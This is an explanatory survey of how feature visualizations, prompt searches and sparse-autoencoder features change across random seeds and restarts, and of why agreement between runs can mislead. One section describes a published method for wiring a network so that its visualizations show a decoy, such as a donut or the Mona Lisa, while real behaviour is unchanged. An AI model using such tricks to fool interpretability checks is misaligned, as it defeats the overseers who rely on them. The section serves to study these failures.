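# Stability of optimization-based explanations across random seeds and restarts

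## What these explanations are and where randomness enters

An optimization-based explanation describes some internal part of a neural network through a search. A program called the optimizer starts with a guess, which may be an image, a line of text or a large table of numbers. It scores the guess and changes it step by step to improve the score. The final result is the explanation. The initial guess is usually random, so separate runs can produce different explanations of the same network, which researchers then have to reconcile. In this field, stability means agreement between the final results of separate runs.

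A neural network processes its input in layers of neurons. For a given input, each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the output of the previous layer. The activations of a whole layer can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) call activation space in *Feature Visualization*. The unit is the part of the network under study. It can be a single neuron, a channel or a direction in activation space. A channel, in an image network, is the group of neurons that apply the same pattern detector at different places in the picture. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons.

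Researchers study directions because single neurons are often poor units of analysis. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the photograph classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A neuron with several unrelated triggers is called polysemantic. A direction that combines many neurons may have a single meaning even if none of those neurons does.

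### Searching over pixels, tokens and weights

The oldest of these searches changes the pixels of an image until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. This is activation maximization. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write a(x) for the unit's activation on an image x and give the simplest version as gradient ascent:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

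The starting image x₀ is random noise. The derivative gives the change in each pixel that raises the activation fastest, and ε sets the step size. The network's weights stay fixed. For instance, to see what the "bell pepper" output of an image classifier responds to, a researcher starts from noise and repeats the step until the activation is high. Maximizing the activation alone tends to produce fine-grained patterns that no person can recognize, so most versions maximize the activation minus a penalty for unnatural images.

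With small enough steps, gradient ascent increases a unit's activation until it reaches a local optimum, a picture that no small change can improve, even if a very different picture would activate the unit far more. The activation of a unit deep in a network is a non-convex function of the pixels, so it can have many local optima, and the starting noise helps determine which one the search reaches.

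For a language model, the search runs over tokens, the words and word fragments in the model's fixed vocabulary. A token can't be adjusted gradually like the brightness of a pixel, so the program swaps whole tokens. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, start from random prompts of twelve tokens. The program uses derivatives to shortlist promising replacements at each position, then makes many variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced at random from the shortlist. It keeps the variants that score best on a mix of high activation and natural-sounding text. One of the units they study is a neuron in the language model Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". A prompt search gets stuck much as an image search does, at a prompt that no single swap improves.

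Both of these searches take the unit as given. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces the units themselves. An SAE is a small network that rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It computes a code z and from the code a reconstruction x̂:

z = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

If the layer has d neurons, x has d entries. The code has n entries, usually many more than d. Each column of D is one direction in activation space, and a feature is one such column together with its coefficient in z, which varies from input to input. The function σ sets most of the coefficients to zero; b and c are constant offsets. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to lower a loss, averaged over a great many activations:

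L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The squared distance measures the reconstruction error, S(z) penalizes a code that uses too much of the dictionary, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. In a ReLU SAE, σ turns negative values into zero and S(z) is the sum of the coefficients, known as the L1 penalty. In a TopK SAE, σ keeps only the k largest entries of its input and zeroes the rest, so the loss is reconstruction error alone. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) argue for TopK partly because the L1 penalty shrinks every positive coefficient towards zero, including useful ones. TopK also lets the researcher set the number of active features directly, whereas a ReLU SAE requires trial and error with λ. In both designs the loss is non-convex in the weights, so training can settle in different local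 minima.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on a layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. One of these SAEs has a feature that is active on adverbs of frequency such as "often" and "sometimes". Researchers label a feature like this by looking at the texts on which its coefficient is large. An SAE feature can also be the unit in a prompt search, as in *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026), which uses features from Google's Gemma 2 2B. The explanation then depends on two searches, the SAE's training and the prompt search, and either might have come out differently.

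Because features are directions, researchers usually compare them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths do not affect it.

### What a seed changes

A computer generates its "random" numbers by a fixed rule from a starting number, the seed, so a program's random choices repeat unless the seed changes. Programs differ in which choices the seed controls. A run is one complete search or training from one seed, and a restart is a further run on the same unit from another starting point. Separate runs can differ in their starting point, the order of the data, the settings of the method and the network under study, and these differences are easy to confuse.

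| What varies | Image search | Prompt search | SAE training | Does a new seed change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Noise image | Random tokens | Initial W and D | Usually |
| Data order, or random choices on the way | Random shifts, rotations and rescalings of the picture | Which swaps to try | Order of the activations | Depends on the program |
| Settings | Step size, penalty on unnatural images | Prompt length, weight on natural text | n, and k or λ | No |
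| The network itself | Retrained classifier | Retrained language model | Retrained language model | Only a seed for the network's own training |

The first row includes "usually" because some researchers start from a chosen image or a hand-written prompt, in which case the seed doesn't determine the starting point. Data order matters for SAEs because they train on small batches of activations, and each batch changes the weights slightly before the next one is processed. Image and prompt searches have no training data to shuffle, but random choices during the search can make two runs diverge even from the same starting point.

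Settings can also change the answer, although they are not random. *Feature Visualization* describes how rescaling the space in which an image search takes its steps leaves every optimum in place but changes which one the search reaches from a given start. Two runs with the same seed but different settings are therefore not the same experiment.

In papers on SAEs, "seed" can refer to different sources of randomness. Paulo and Belrose change only the initial weights and train all their SAEs on the same data in the same order. In Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, one seed sets both the initial weights and the data samples. Sometimes the difference is unintentional. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that combine images and text, reports that its seed was never passed to the routine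 that shuffles the training data, so the runs differed in initial weights but not in data order.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, offer a cleaner protocol. They give each source of randomness its own seed, then vary one seed over many runs while holding the others constant. Two runs with the same seeds may still differ slightly, because some low-level software for graphics chips runs faster by using operations whose results do not repeat exactly. No seed controls this variation, and researchers can remove it only by switching the behaviour off, which slows training.

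Retraining the network is a separate source of randomness. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained Pythia language models of five sizes nine times each, with new seeds for the initial weights and the make-up of the training batches. SAEs trained on two of these models of the same size describe different networks, so if their dictionaries disagree, the cause may be the networks, the SAEs or both. Separating these causes requires at least a second SAE on the same network.

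### Why two runs may disagree

Two runs that differ only in their seed can return different explanations for at least four reasons, and these call for different responses.

The unit may really have several facets, meaning distinct kinds of input to which it responds strongly. *Feature Visualization* shows a neuron that responds to various kinds of ball. One run might produce something like a football and another something like a tennis ball, and each image would correctly show part of what the neuron responds to. The facets may share an obvious theme, as they do here, or have none, as with the neuron that responds to cats and cars.

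Disagreement can also arise from an arbitrary choice among equally good descriptions of the same structure. If activations spread evenly in all directions over a flat plane, four features that point north, east, south and west can rebuild any point on the plane with non-negative coefficients. The same four features turned by 45 degrees do this equally well, with the same average error and the same average sparsity. Each feature in one set has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 to the two nearest features in the other. The data favour neither set, so the seed determines which one is found. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, call this basis ambiguity. In statistical terms, the features are not identifiable, because more than one set satisfies the objective equally well on the same data.

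One of the searches may instead have failed or stopped too soon. Cardoso and colleagues describe a hypothetical feature that fires only on the token "foo" and a search that can only add tokens to the end of the prompt. The search would keep adding "foo", even though a better prompt might need different words earlier on. In SAEs, a feature can become dead, meaning that its coefficient is zero on every input. Reconstruction error then no longer changes the feature's direction, which stays roughly where training left it. Dead features from two runs will rarely point the same way, and their disagreement carries no information about the network.

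The fourth possibility is that the runs agree but the comparison fails to show it. Paulo and Belrose describe a "shuffled" SAE, made by reordering the rows of a trained SAE's W and rearranging the entries of b and the columns of D to match. It computes exactly the same reconstruction from the same features, but a program that compares features by index would report two unrelated dictionaries. This is why researchers match up the features before comparing them. Similarly, a pixel-by-pixel measure can give a large difference between two images of the same pattern if one is shifted a few pixels to the left.

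*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries, uses somewhat different categories: estimation error, which includes variance across seeds; misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted form fits poorly; non-identifiability; and a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. Equally good descriptions belong under non-identifiability, and a failed search fits best under estimation error. Several facets are arguably a case of misspecification, because a single picture can't describe a unit that needs three or four. The faulty comparison has no exact counterpart, because the fault is in how the explanations are tested and can occur even when both explanations are fine.

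These causes can occur together. A dictionary may contain some features that appear in every run, some that depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, and some that are dead. A single agreement score for two runs can therefore mix all three.

### What "the feature for X" assumes

Researchers often write that they have found "the feature for" some concept, such as a language or a kind of error. The word "the" implies that another run would have found it too. Paulo and Belrose trace this assumption to a larger hope that an SAE could list all the features in a model, which would let someone check, for example, that the model will never lie. That hope seems to require one objective way of dividing a network into features.

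Everyday uses of features rest on the same assumption. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point to steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a feature's direction to its activations, and ablation, which removes a feature to see what breaks. Either intervention can have a real effect even if only one seed produces the feature, because the direction exists in activation space regardless of which run found it. But it is then doubtful that the network itself uses the feature as a distinct part. Song and colleagues also note that feature labels, which take a lot of work to write, carry over to a new dictionary only if its features correspond to the old ones.

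Negative findings can also depend on the seed. If an auditor finds no feature for deception in an SAE's dictionary, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception, because an SAE trained from another seed might have contained such a feature.

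## Restarting the search for an image that activates a unit

The image that activation maximization produces depends on both the unit and the search. Researchers constrain the search so that people can make sense of the images, and the more tightly they constrain it, the less the images can vary between starting points. Agreement between restarts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what other images the search could have produced.

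With a penalty for unnatural images, the goal is to find

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here R(x) is the penalty and λ is its weight. Gradient ascent from noise works as before, except that each step now raises the whole score and not the activation alone:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · (∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ − λ ∂R(xₜ)/∂xₜ)

The program stops after a set number of steps or when the activation stops rising, and the image it has reached may not be x*.

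### How each choice narrows the result

Nguyen and colleagues list several penalties that can serve as R. Some apply to extreme pixel intensities, and others to total variation, the summed difference between neighbouring pixels, which is large for speckle and small for smooth shading. Some programs have no explicit R and instead blur the image a little at each step. A penalty moves the optima, though a speckled image can still score highest if it activates the unit strongly enough. If a unit responds to both fur and smooth balls, a heavy smoothness penalty favours the balls.

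With random jitter, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount before each step. A pattern that activates the unit only when every pixel is in exactly the right place gets stronger at one step and weaker at the next, so it never builds up. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) search for images that activate units inside the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. For one of their SAE features, weak jitter produced a muddy, crowd-like texture, while stronger jitter produced a clear cable-like structure. Cables also appear in the training images that activate this feature, so the stronger jitter seems to have given a better picture of what the feature responds to.

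Many programs adjust the image in frequency space, describing it as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and changing the strength of each wave instead of each pixel. If the program keeps all the waves, it can still reach any image, though it may arrive at a different one than a search over pixels would. If it drops the fine waves, it can't produce detailed images. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, use waves to make 256×256 pictures, but they work in grey and keep only the waves that fit on a 64×64 grid. That leaves about 4,100 free numbers, compared with almost 200,000 for a full colour picture of the same size. Their network, TRIBE v2, predicts activity in the human brain from video. When they allowed colour, the predicted activity of a face-selective region hardly changed (0.343 against 0.339), but a fine pink and teal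 texture covered the face.

A generative image model restricts the search much further. In 2016, *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* introduced a search through a generator G, a separate network that turns a short code h into a realistic picture. The program changes the code instead of the pixels:

h* = argmax [a(G(h)) − λR(h)]

The search can return only pictures that G can draw, even if some other image would activate the unit more strongly. Nguyen and colleagues report that the results look far more natural but have limited diversity, and resemble the nine real images that activate the unit most. *DEXTER* (2025) applies the same idea to Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that turns noise into a picture guided by a text prompt. The search chooses words for the prompt and scores them by the classifier's response to the resulting picture, so it can't find a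 pattern that a short prompt can't describe. Bladon and Bent avoid generators because a face in the result may come from the faces that the generator learned to draw, and not from the unit.

Researchers also choose the starting image. Some begin from an average of training photographs, which gives more coherent pictures. Szokalski and Modrzejewski start from a picture that Stable Diffusion generates while they steer its activations towards the unit. They needed an alternative to noise because searches that began from noise also ended in noise for all twelve units on which they compared the two starting points.

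### What restarts have found

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced activation maximization in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* and tested it with restarts. They trained two kinds of small network on 28×28 images of handwritten digits and on 12×12 patches of natural photographs. For each unit, they ran the search from nine noise images, rescaling the image after every step to keep its length as a vector fixed. Most starts gave roughly the same pattern, and the final activations were also close.

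The researchers were surprised that the restarted searches settled on one answer, because the activation of a unit in the third layer is a highly non-convex function of the image. They wrote that either they had been "consistently lucky" or these units had something close to a single peak. The searches did not settle on one answer for patches of 20×20 pixels. The researchers suspected that the method had worked on the smaller images because those images were so simple.

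Ten years later, Nguyen and colleagues still reported that, for photograph classifiers, searches from different random images "often converge to similar results". They regarded this as a problem. One of their examples is a unit in CaffeNet, a classifier from the early 2010s, that responds to both human and lion faces. If every search ends at a human face, the results agree but don't show that the unit also responds to lion faces.

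Recent tests use much larger networks. Bladon and Bent searched for images using TRIBE v2, which predicts activity at about 20,000 points on the cortex. For each of seven regions of the visual cortex, they ran five seeds with the same settings for 3,000 steps. Each search maximized the average prediction over one region minus the average over the rest. Within each region, all five seeds produced the same kind of pattern in different layouts. The patterns were always streaks for MT, which responds to motion, and parts of faces, such as eyes and noses, for the fusiform face area.

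The most consistent pictures came from the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes. All five showed fields of parallel straight lines. Bladon and Bent were least comfortable interpreting this region, since the lines did not look much like scenes or buildings. Their evidence for stability is also weaker than it may seem, because they judged similarity by eye and replaced one of the five face pictures with the clearest face their method had produced.

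Szokalski and Modrzejewski also used five seeds per unit and compared the pictures by eye. Here the seed changes the generated starting picture, and all five starting pictures already lean towards the unit, which could create some of the agreement. That doesn't seem to explain their most striking SAE feature, for which the searches consistently ended in strokes running from top left to bottom right even though the starting pictures had no consistent diagonal structure. Another SAE feature gave human figures across seeds at two of the three stages of image generation they examined.

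Single channels of the same layer gave worse results. For one channel, the search produced butterfly shapes at one stage and noise that changed with the seed at two others. The highest activation it reached for this channel was 11.7, compared with 2.5 to 3.5 in normal use. Szokalski and Modrzejewski conclude that the search succeeded in raising the activation but found images that mean nothing to a person.

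They also found a pattern that came from the seed alone. While tuning the starting images, they saw a house-like shape for one channel, then saw the same shape for unrelated channels under the same seed. If they had looked only at the first channel, they might have mistaken the house for a facet of that channel that one seed happened to reveal. Comparing several units under the same seed is an easy way to detect this.

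Some of the variation between restarts doesn't come from the starting point. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) ran six searches for each class with the same starting noise image, seed and settings, and they still produced similar but different pictures. Bladon and Bent also got different results from identical seeds, which they attribute to low-precision arithmetic on the graphics card. Runs with the same seed are therefore a useful baseline. If runs with different seeds vary no more than these do, the starting point probably isn't causing the variation.

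### Why agreeing restarts can miss a facet

Suppose that a unit has a second facet and that 5% of noise starts lead to it. Each restart misses it with probability 0.95, so ten independent restarts all miss it with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. To have a 95% chance of seeing the facet at least once, a researcher needs enough restarts n that 0.95ⁿ is at most 0.05. The smallest such n is 59. Rarer facets quickly become expensive:

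| Share of starts that lead to the facet | Chance that 5 restarts all miss it | Chance that 10 restarts all miss it | Restarts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.11 | 14 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.35 | 29 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.60 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 299 |

The same arithmetic limits what agreement can exclude. If 45% of starts led to some other facet, five restarts would still all miss it about one time in twenty. Five matching pictures, as in the brain study, therefore rule out only facets that at least about 45% of starts would reach. For the nine starts of Erhan and colleagues, that threshold is about 28%.

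More restarts help only if some of them lead to the missing facet. The share of noise starts that lead to a facet depends on the search and may have little to do with how often the unit responds to that facet on real inputs. A unit might respond to lion faces in thousands of photographs even though a search from noise almost never produces one. If the penalty or the generator excludes the facet, no number of restarts will find it. Methods designed to find several facets change the starts or the objective instead of adding seeds.

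Researchers can also lose a facet after the search has found it. When restarts disagree, Erhan and colleagues suggest averaging the pictures, showing them all, or keeping the one with the highest activation. An average of a football and a tennis ball may resemble neither. Keeping only the picture with the highest activation hides any facet with a slightly lower peak, and doesn't reliably select the clearest picture. In Bladon and Bent's test, the face picture with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, and they recommend choosing by eye from the pictures produced by all the restarts.

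### Images that are repeatable and misleading

Even if every possible restart gave the same picture, the picture might have little to do with the unit's normal behaviour. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which this happens. They began with InceptionV1 and two of its output units, one for feathers (F) and one for donuts (D). They then added a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a picture from an image search. With a large constant k, the wiring amounts to this:

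B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

When the input is a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and the new unit A responds to feathers. When the input is an image generated by the search, E is 0, so C is zero and A responds to donuts. Visualizing A therefore produces a donut, although A ignores donuts in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues applied this circuit to the whole output layer, and the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the circuit, they could make the search return any picture, including the Mona Lisa.

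Restarting the search from different noise would not expose the trick. E classifies the image as synthetic at every step of such a search, so every noise start should lead to the donut. A search that begins from a photograph would at least start on the feather side.

Their other method, which needs no classifier, relies on the fact that an image search usually drives a unit far beyond its normal range. In the brain study, for example, the optimized face produced about four times the predicted activity of a real photograph. Geirhos and colleagues added units to ResNet-50, another photograph classifier, with a threshold so high that an image search activated them but no natural image in the training data did. Searches on all 512 units in one layer then produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not change.

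Few people have reason to expect a sabotaged network like these, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. For each class, they compared the activations that real photographs and the optimized picture produce in each layer. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is typical for two photographs of the same class and 0 for photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the optimized pictures scored close to 0, so a picture made for the cat unit was about as dissimilar to photographs of cats as to photographs of aeroplanes. Similarity rose only in the last third.

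Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since an optimized picture may well have unusual edges and colours. The low scores in the middle layers are more worrying because units there respond to parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should have the same parts as a real cat. The test covers only output units and one method of making the pictures.

The theoretical part of the paper assumes a perfect search. Let f(x) be a unit's activation on image x, between 0 and 1. The user receives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with the two values, f_max and f_min, and must predict f for new images. Always guessing the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, gives an error of at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method of using the two images can guarantee a smaller maximum error if the user knows only that f is a neural network. For any such f, there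 is another network f′ with the same two images and values on which the user's method errs by at least half the range on at least one image. They also prove that the user can't be guaranteed to tell whether a new image's activation is closer to f_max or f_min.

Knowing that the network came from ordinary training, or that f is convex, is not enough to restore the guarantee. The guarantee holds in full only for very simple functions, such as a constant or a straight line in a single input.

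The theorems are worst-case results that show a misleading f′ exists, but not how often training produces one. Because they assume the search has already found the true maximum, more restarts cannot help. Geirhos and colleagues still consider optimized images useful for exploration, but they advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis and recommend looking at real images as well.

### When the network itself is retrained

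All of these tests restart the search on a fixed network. Retraining the network is a harder test, but units are usually difficult to compare across networks because channel 12 of one has no particular counterpart in the next. Networks that predict the responses of real neurons don't have this problem, since every retrained network has an output for the same biological neuron.

In *Reproducibility of predictive networks for mouse visual cortex* (2024), Turishcheva, Burg and colleagues used recordings from seven mice viewing greyscale natural images. Each model has a core, which computes a set of image patterns shared by all neurons, and a readout, which gives each neuron its own location in the image and its own weights on those patterns. Each neuron's 128 weights serve as a description of what it does. For each version of the model, they trained three networks with different initial weights.

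Each network learns its own core, so the descriptions can't be compared number by number. Turishcheva and colleagues asked whether the same neurons end up in the same groups. They clustered the descriptions from each network and compared the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. An older "factorized" readout gave more consistent groups than the newer "Gaussian" one, which predicts responses better. A uniform L1 penalty on the Gaussian weights made the clusters look tidier but not more repeatable. Letting the penalty's strength vary from neuron to neuron improved agreement, but the researchers describe the consistency as "still not very high" in absolute terms. The clustering program also starts randomly, so grouping the same descriptions twice can give quite different results where clusters are indistinct.

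They also compared the networks' predictions. One measure was the correlation between two networks' predicted responses for the same neurons. Another was the error in four standard tuning properties, such as how strongly a neuron's response depends on the angle of a striped pattern. An error of 1 means that one network's value for a neuron predicts another network's value no better than the average over all neurons does.

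| Version of the model | Correlation of predicted responses | Error in the four tuning properties |
|---|---|---|
| Factorized readout | 0.81 | 0.50 to 0.78 |
| Gaussian, no penalty | 0.76 | 0.69 to 0.85 |
| Gaussian, uniform penalty (weight 50) | 0.86 | 0.92 to 1.26 |
| Gaussian, penalty varying by neuron | 0.85 | 0.81 to 1.02 |
| Gaussian, no penalty, surplus channels removed | 0.85 | 0.71 to 0.92 |

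The version with the highest correlation in this table has the largest tuning errors. Networks can evidently give similar responses in general but differ in a particular neuron's preferred stimulus. The theorems of Geirhos and colleagues describe this kind of freedom. Training fits the networks to natural images, which do not include the artificial stripes that the tuning properties depend on.

To find the best image for each neuron, Turishcheva and colleagues tried a large grid of Gabor patches (small striped patterns that fade out at the edges) instead of using gradient ascent, and kept the patch with the highest predicted response. They judged the best patches for ten example neurons "somewhat consistent" across three seeds. A grid search has no random start, so any disagreement between seeds comes from the retrained networks.

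One likely cause is that the core has more channels than it needs, so it can represent the same neuron in several ways. Turishcheva and colleagues tested this by repeatedly removing the least useful channel and briefly retraining the network. They could remove between a third and a half of the channels without losing accuracy. After this, the best patches agreed much better across seeds in the networks without a penalty, but in the heavily penalized networks they agreed less than before and shifted towards finer stripes than are biologically plausible.

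## Searching for several facets of one unit

Searches from different noise images often produce similar pictures even when a unit has several facets, so researchers who want to see the other facets have to build variety into the search. Some start from varied images, some optimize for differences between the pictures, and some steer each picture towards a chosen set of images. All of these methods can also create variety that has little to do with the unit.

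### Why noise is not enough

*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) uses two kinds of cell from the brain's visual cortex to explain the problem. A simple cell responds to a small patch of light and dark stripes only if they have the right angle, width and position, or phase. A complex cell also prefers one angle and width, but it responds to the stripes at any phase.

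If a complex cell responded equally to all phases, searches from different noise images would end at different phases, and a few restarts would show the variety. Cadena and colleagues also describe a more realistic model cell. Every phase gives more than 80% of the maximum activation, but one phase is slightly better than the rest, so gradient ascent tends to end there. When they searched for six pictures with no reward for variety, four of the six showed the best phase, which makes the complex cell look much like a simple one.

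More restarts would not help much here. Most phases of the complex cell have no peak of their own, so a search that runs to convergence will not stop at them.

### Starting from different kinds of photograph

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, suspected that a noise image leaves too much undecided. In a picture for a "bell pepper" unit, one area might turn into part of a red pepper while another turns into part of a green one. They therefore start each search from an average of photographs of one kind:

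1. Collect images that activate the unit. For an output unit, they take all of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of its class. For a unit inside the network, they take the 1,000 images or image patches that activate it most, from a separate set of 50,000 images.
2. Run each image through the network and record its activations in a late layer, a list of 4,096 numbers. For a unit inside the network, they use the unit's own layer.
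3. Shorten each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most.
4. Arrange the images on a flat map with t-SNE, a program that places images with similar lists close together.
5. Divide the map into k clusters with k-means, which moves k centres until each is at the average position of the images nearest to it. They use k = 10.
6. For each cluster, average the 15 images nearest to the centre and run activation maximization from that average.

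For a "grocery store" unit, the results include rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. The bell pepper unit gives a single red pepper on a white background, several yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. Units in the first two layers have no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, facets differ more and more, first in details such as rotation and colour, then in the kind of object.

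Some of this variety comes from the method. The average image supplies the colours and rough layout. For an output unit, step 1 selects photographs by label, not activation, so the clusters show how photographs of peppers differ, whether or not the unit is sensitive to those differences. K-means also returns ten clusters even if the images form three groups or none. Nguyen and colleagues set k by hand and call finding the true number of facets an open question. The clusters may also change with the seed, as Turishcheva and colleagues found when they grouped mouse neurons.

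But the result doesn't always resemble the starting image. When Nguyen and colleagues started from a photograph of a stuffed or cut-open pepper, the search produced a whole pepper. They suggest that the network may never have learned to connect stuffing with peppers. But stuffed and whole peppers share their colour and shiny skin, and whole peppers are so common that their optimum may attract most nearby starts. Only the first explanation would mean the unit has no stuffed-pepper facet. For one unit inside the network, searches from images as different as a white photocopier and a truck both ended in "a yellow dog".

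Other pictures seem to combine several things. The picture for one unit in the sixth layer shows a cross between a scuba diver and a turtle, and the images that activate the unit most also include whales and sharks. Ten clusters may have been too few to separate these animals, or the unit may respond to anything underwater. Nguyen and colleagues tried two methods that trace a unit's activation back to the pixels, but neither settled the question.

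### Rewarding pictures for being different

The approach in *Feature Visualization* needs no photographs. The program optimizes several pictures together and adds a diversity term to the objective. To compare pictures, it first computes a Gram matrix for each one. If cᵢ(p) is the response of channel i at position p in some layer, the matrix has the entries

Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ cᵢ(p) cⱼ(p)

An entry is large when channels i and j are active in the same places. The sum runs over all positions, so the matrix describes the textures in a picture but not their arrangement. The diversity term treats each matrix as one long vector:

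diversity = −Σ cos(G⁽ˢ⁾, G⁽ᵗ⁾), summed over all pictures s ≠ t

The program then maximizes the activations plus a weight λ times this term.

The diversity term can correct a wrong impression of what a unit detects. For one unit, ordinary optimization produced a picture with eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to fur texture. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and one that activated the unit showed a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

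*Feature Visualization* also warns that the diversity term can add unrelated things to a picture, such as eyes, or make the pictures differ in unnatural ways. For the unit that responds to balls, a person might want one picture of a football and another of a golf ball, but the term has no information about which differences make sense to people. In a later survey, Nguyen and colleagues ask how different two pictures should be and how to measure their similarity, and they leave both questions open.

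Cadena and colleagues offer a partial answer. They maximize

Σ a(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

P(x) is the probability of picture x under a model of natural images, α sets the weight of that term, and d is the distance between two pictures' activations in the preceding layer. The last term rewards only the smallest distance between any two pictures, because the average can be high even when some pictures are nearly identical. Suppose three pictures of a complex cell's stripes show one phase and three show the opposite phase. Their average phase difference is 108 degrees, the same as for six evenly spaced phases, but their smallest difference is 0 degrees, compared with 60 for the evenly spaced set.

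They choose λ by doubling it repeatedly and keeping the largest value at which the average activation stays above a floor. For the model complex cell, a floor of 80% of the maximum gave evenly spaced phases. For VGG-19, a photograph classifier, they set the floor at 90% after looking at the pictures. In one of its layers, the smallest distance between pictures was then at least twice as large as in a search without the diversity term, and up to a hundred times as large for some units.

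Any search that rewards differences between pictures will produce some, so Cadena and colleagues repeated the test on a network with the same design as VGG-19 but random weights. That network's pictures could not become nearly as different from one another as VGG-19's without a larger loss of activation. Training must therefore account for much of the variety in VGG-19's pictures, although this comparison can't show which of a particular unit's pictures are artifacts.

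### Steering the search with sets of images

CLIP is a model trained to match images with their captions, and many of its neurons respond to a subject in several forms. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a Spider-Man neuron that responds to photographs of the costumed hero, comic drawings and images of the word "spider".

Their method, faceted feature visualization, lets the researcher ask for a theme such as faces, text or architecture. The researcher collects images of the theme and trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives a weight to each activation in an early layer, to tell them from ordinary images. The search then maximizes

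f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) is the list of activations in the early layer, f computes the unit's activation from that list, and w holds the probe's weights. The gradient ∇f gives the effect of each early activation on the unit, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. An early activation therefore adds to the reward only if it is typical of the theme and affects the unit. If the unit does not respond to text, the gradient for letter-like patterns is close to zero, so drawing letters adds little to the reward.

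Leaving out the gradient and rewarding the theme directly would be simpler, but Goh and colleagues found that this produced much worse pictures. Even with the gradient, a face in the picture is weak evidence that the unit has a face facet, because the objective rewards faces and the search may therefore produce one even if that lowers the unit's activation. The method is also limited to themes the researcher has thought of.

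The more recent *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) drops activation maximization. Instead, it optimizes a picture so that its activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of a set of reference images. It sorts the values in each channel, for the picture and for the references, and penalizes the squared differences between values of the same rank. For units inside the network, it also weights each activation by its relevance to the unit, so that the grass behind a bird counts for little if the unit detects beaks. To split up a polysemantic neuron, it groups 1,000 image patches with k-means and uses the clusters as references.

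VITAL's pictures activate their units well, even though the search doesn't directly maximize activation. Görgün and colleagues tested this on 90 neurons inside ResNet-50, using the 50 real images that activate each neuron most. A VITAL picture activated the neuron more strongly than a randomly chosen one of these images about 56% of the time, compared with 26% for MACO, an earlier method. But the search makes each picture resemble its reference images, so that resemblance isn't evidence that the cluster is a separate facet.

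### When a facet is real

A facet is real if the unit responds strongly to that kind of input for reasons that don't depend on how the researcher searched. High activation alone is weak evidence of this, because most of these searches select pictures for high activation, and even an artifact will usually have it. It is better evidence if the researcher first sets the picture's brightness and contrast to levels typical of photographs, then compares the unit's response to the picture with its responses to photographs.

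It is better to test a facet on photographs that the search didn't use, since testing a cluster on the same photographs that defined it is circular. It also helps to look beyond the strongest activations, since a facet may appear only at moderate ones. Goh and colleagues did this for a CLIP neuron that responds to Donald Trump. They collected about 650 images across the neuron's whole range of activation and sorted them into categories without seeing the activations. Of the images that activated the neuron above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% were related to Trump. Images with weaker activations included people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence.

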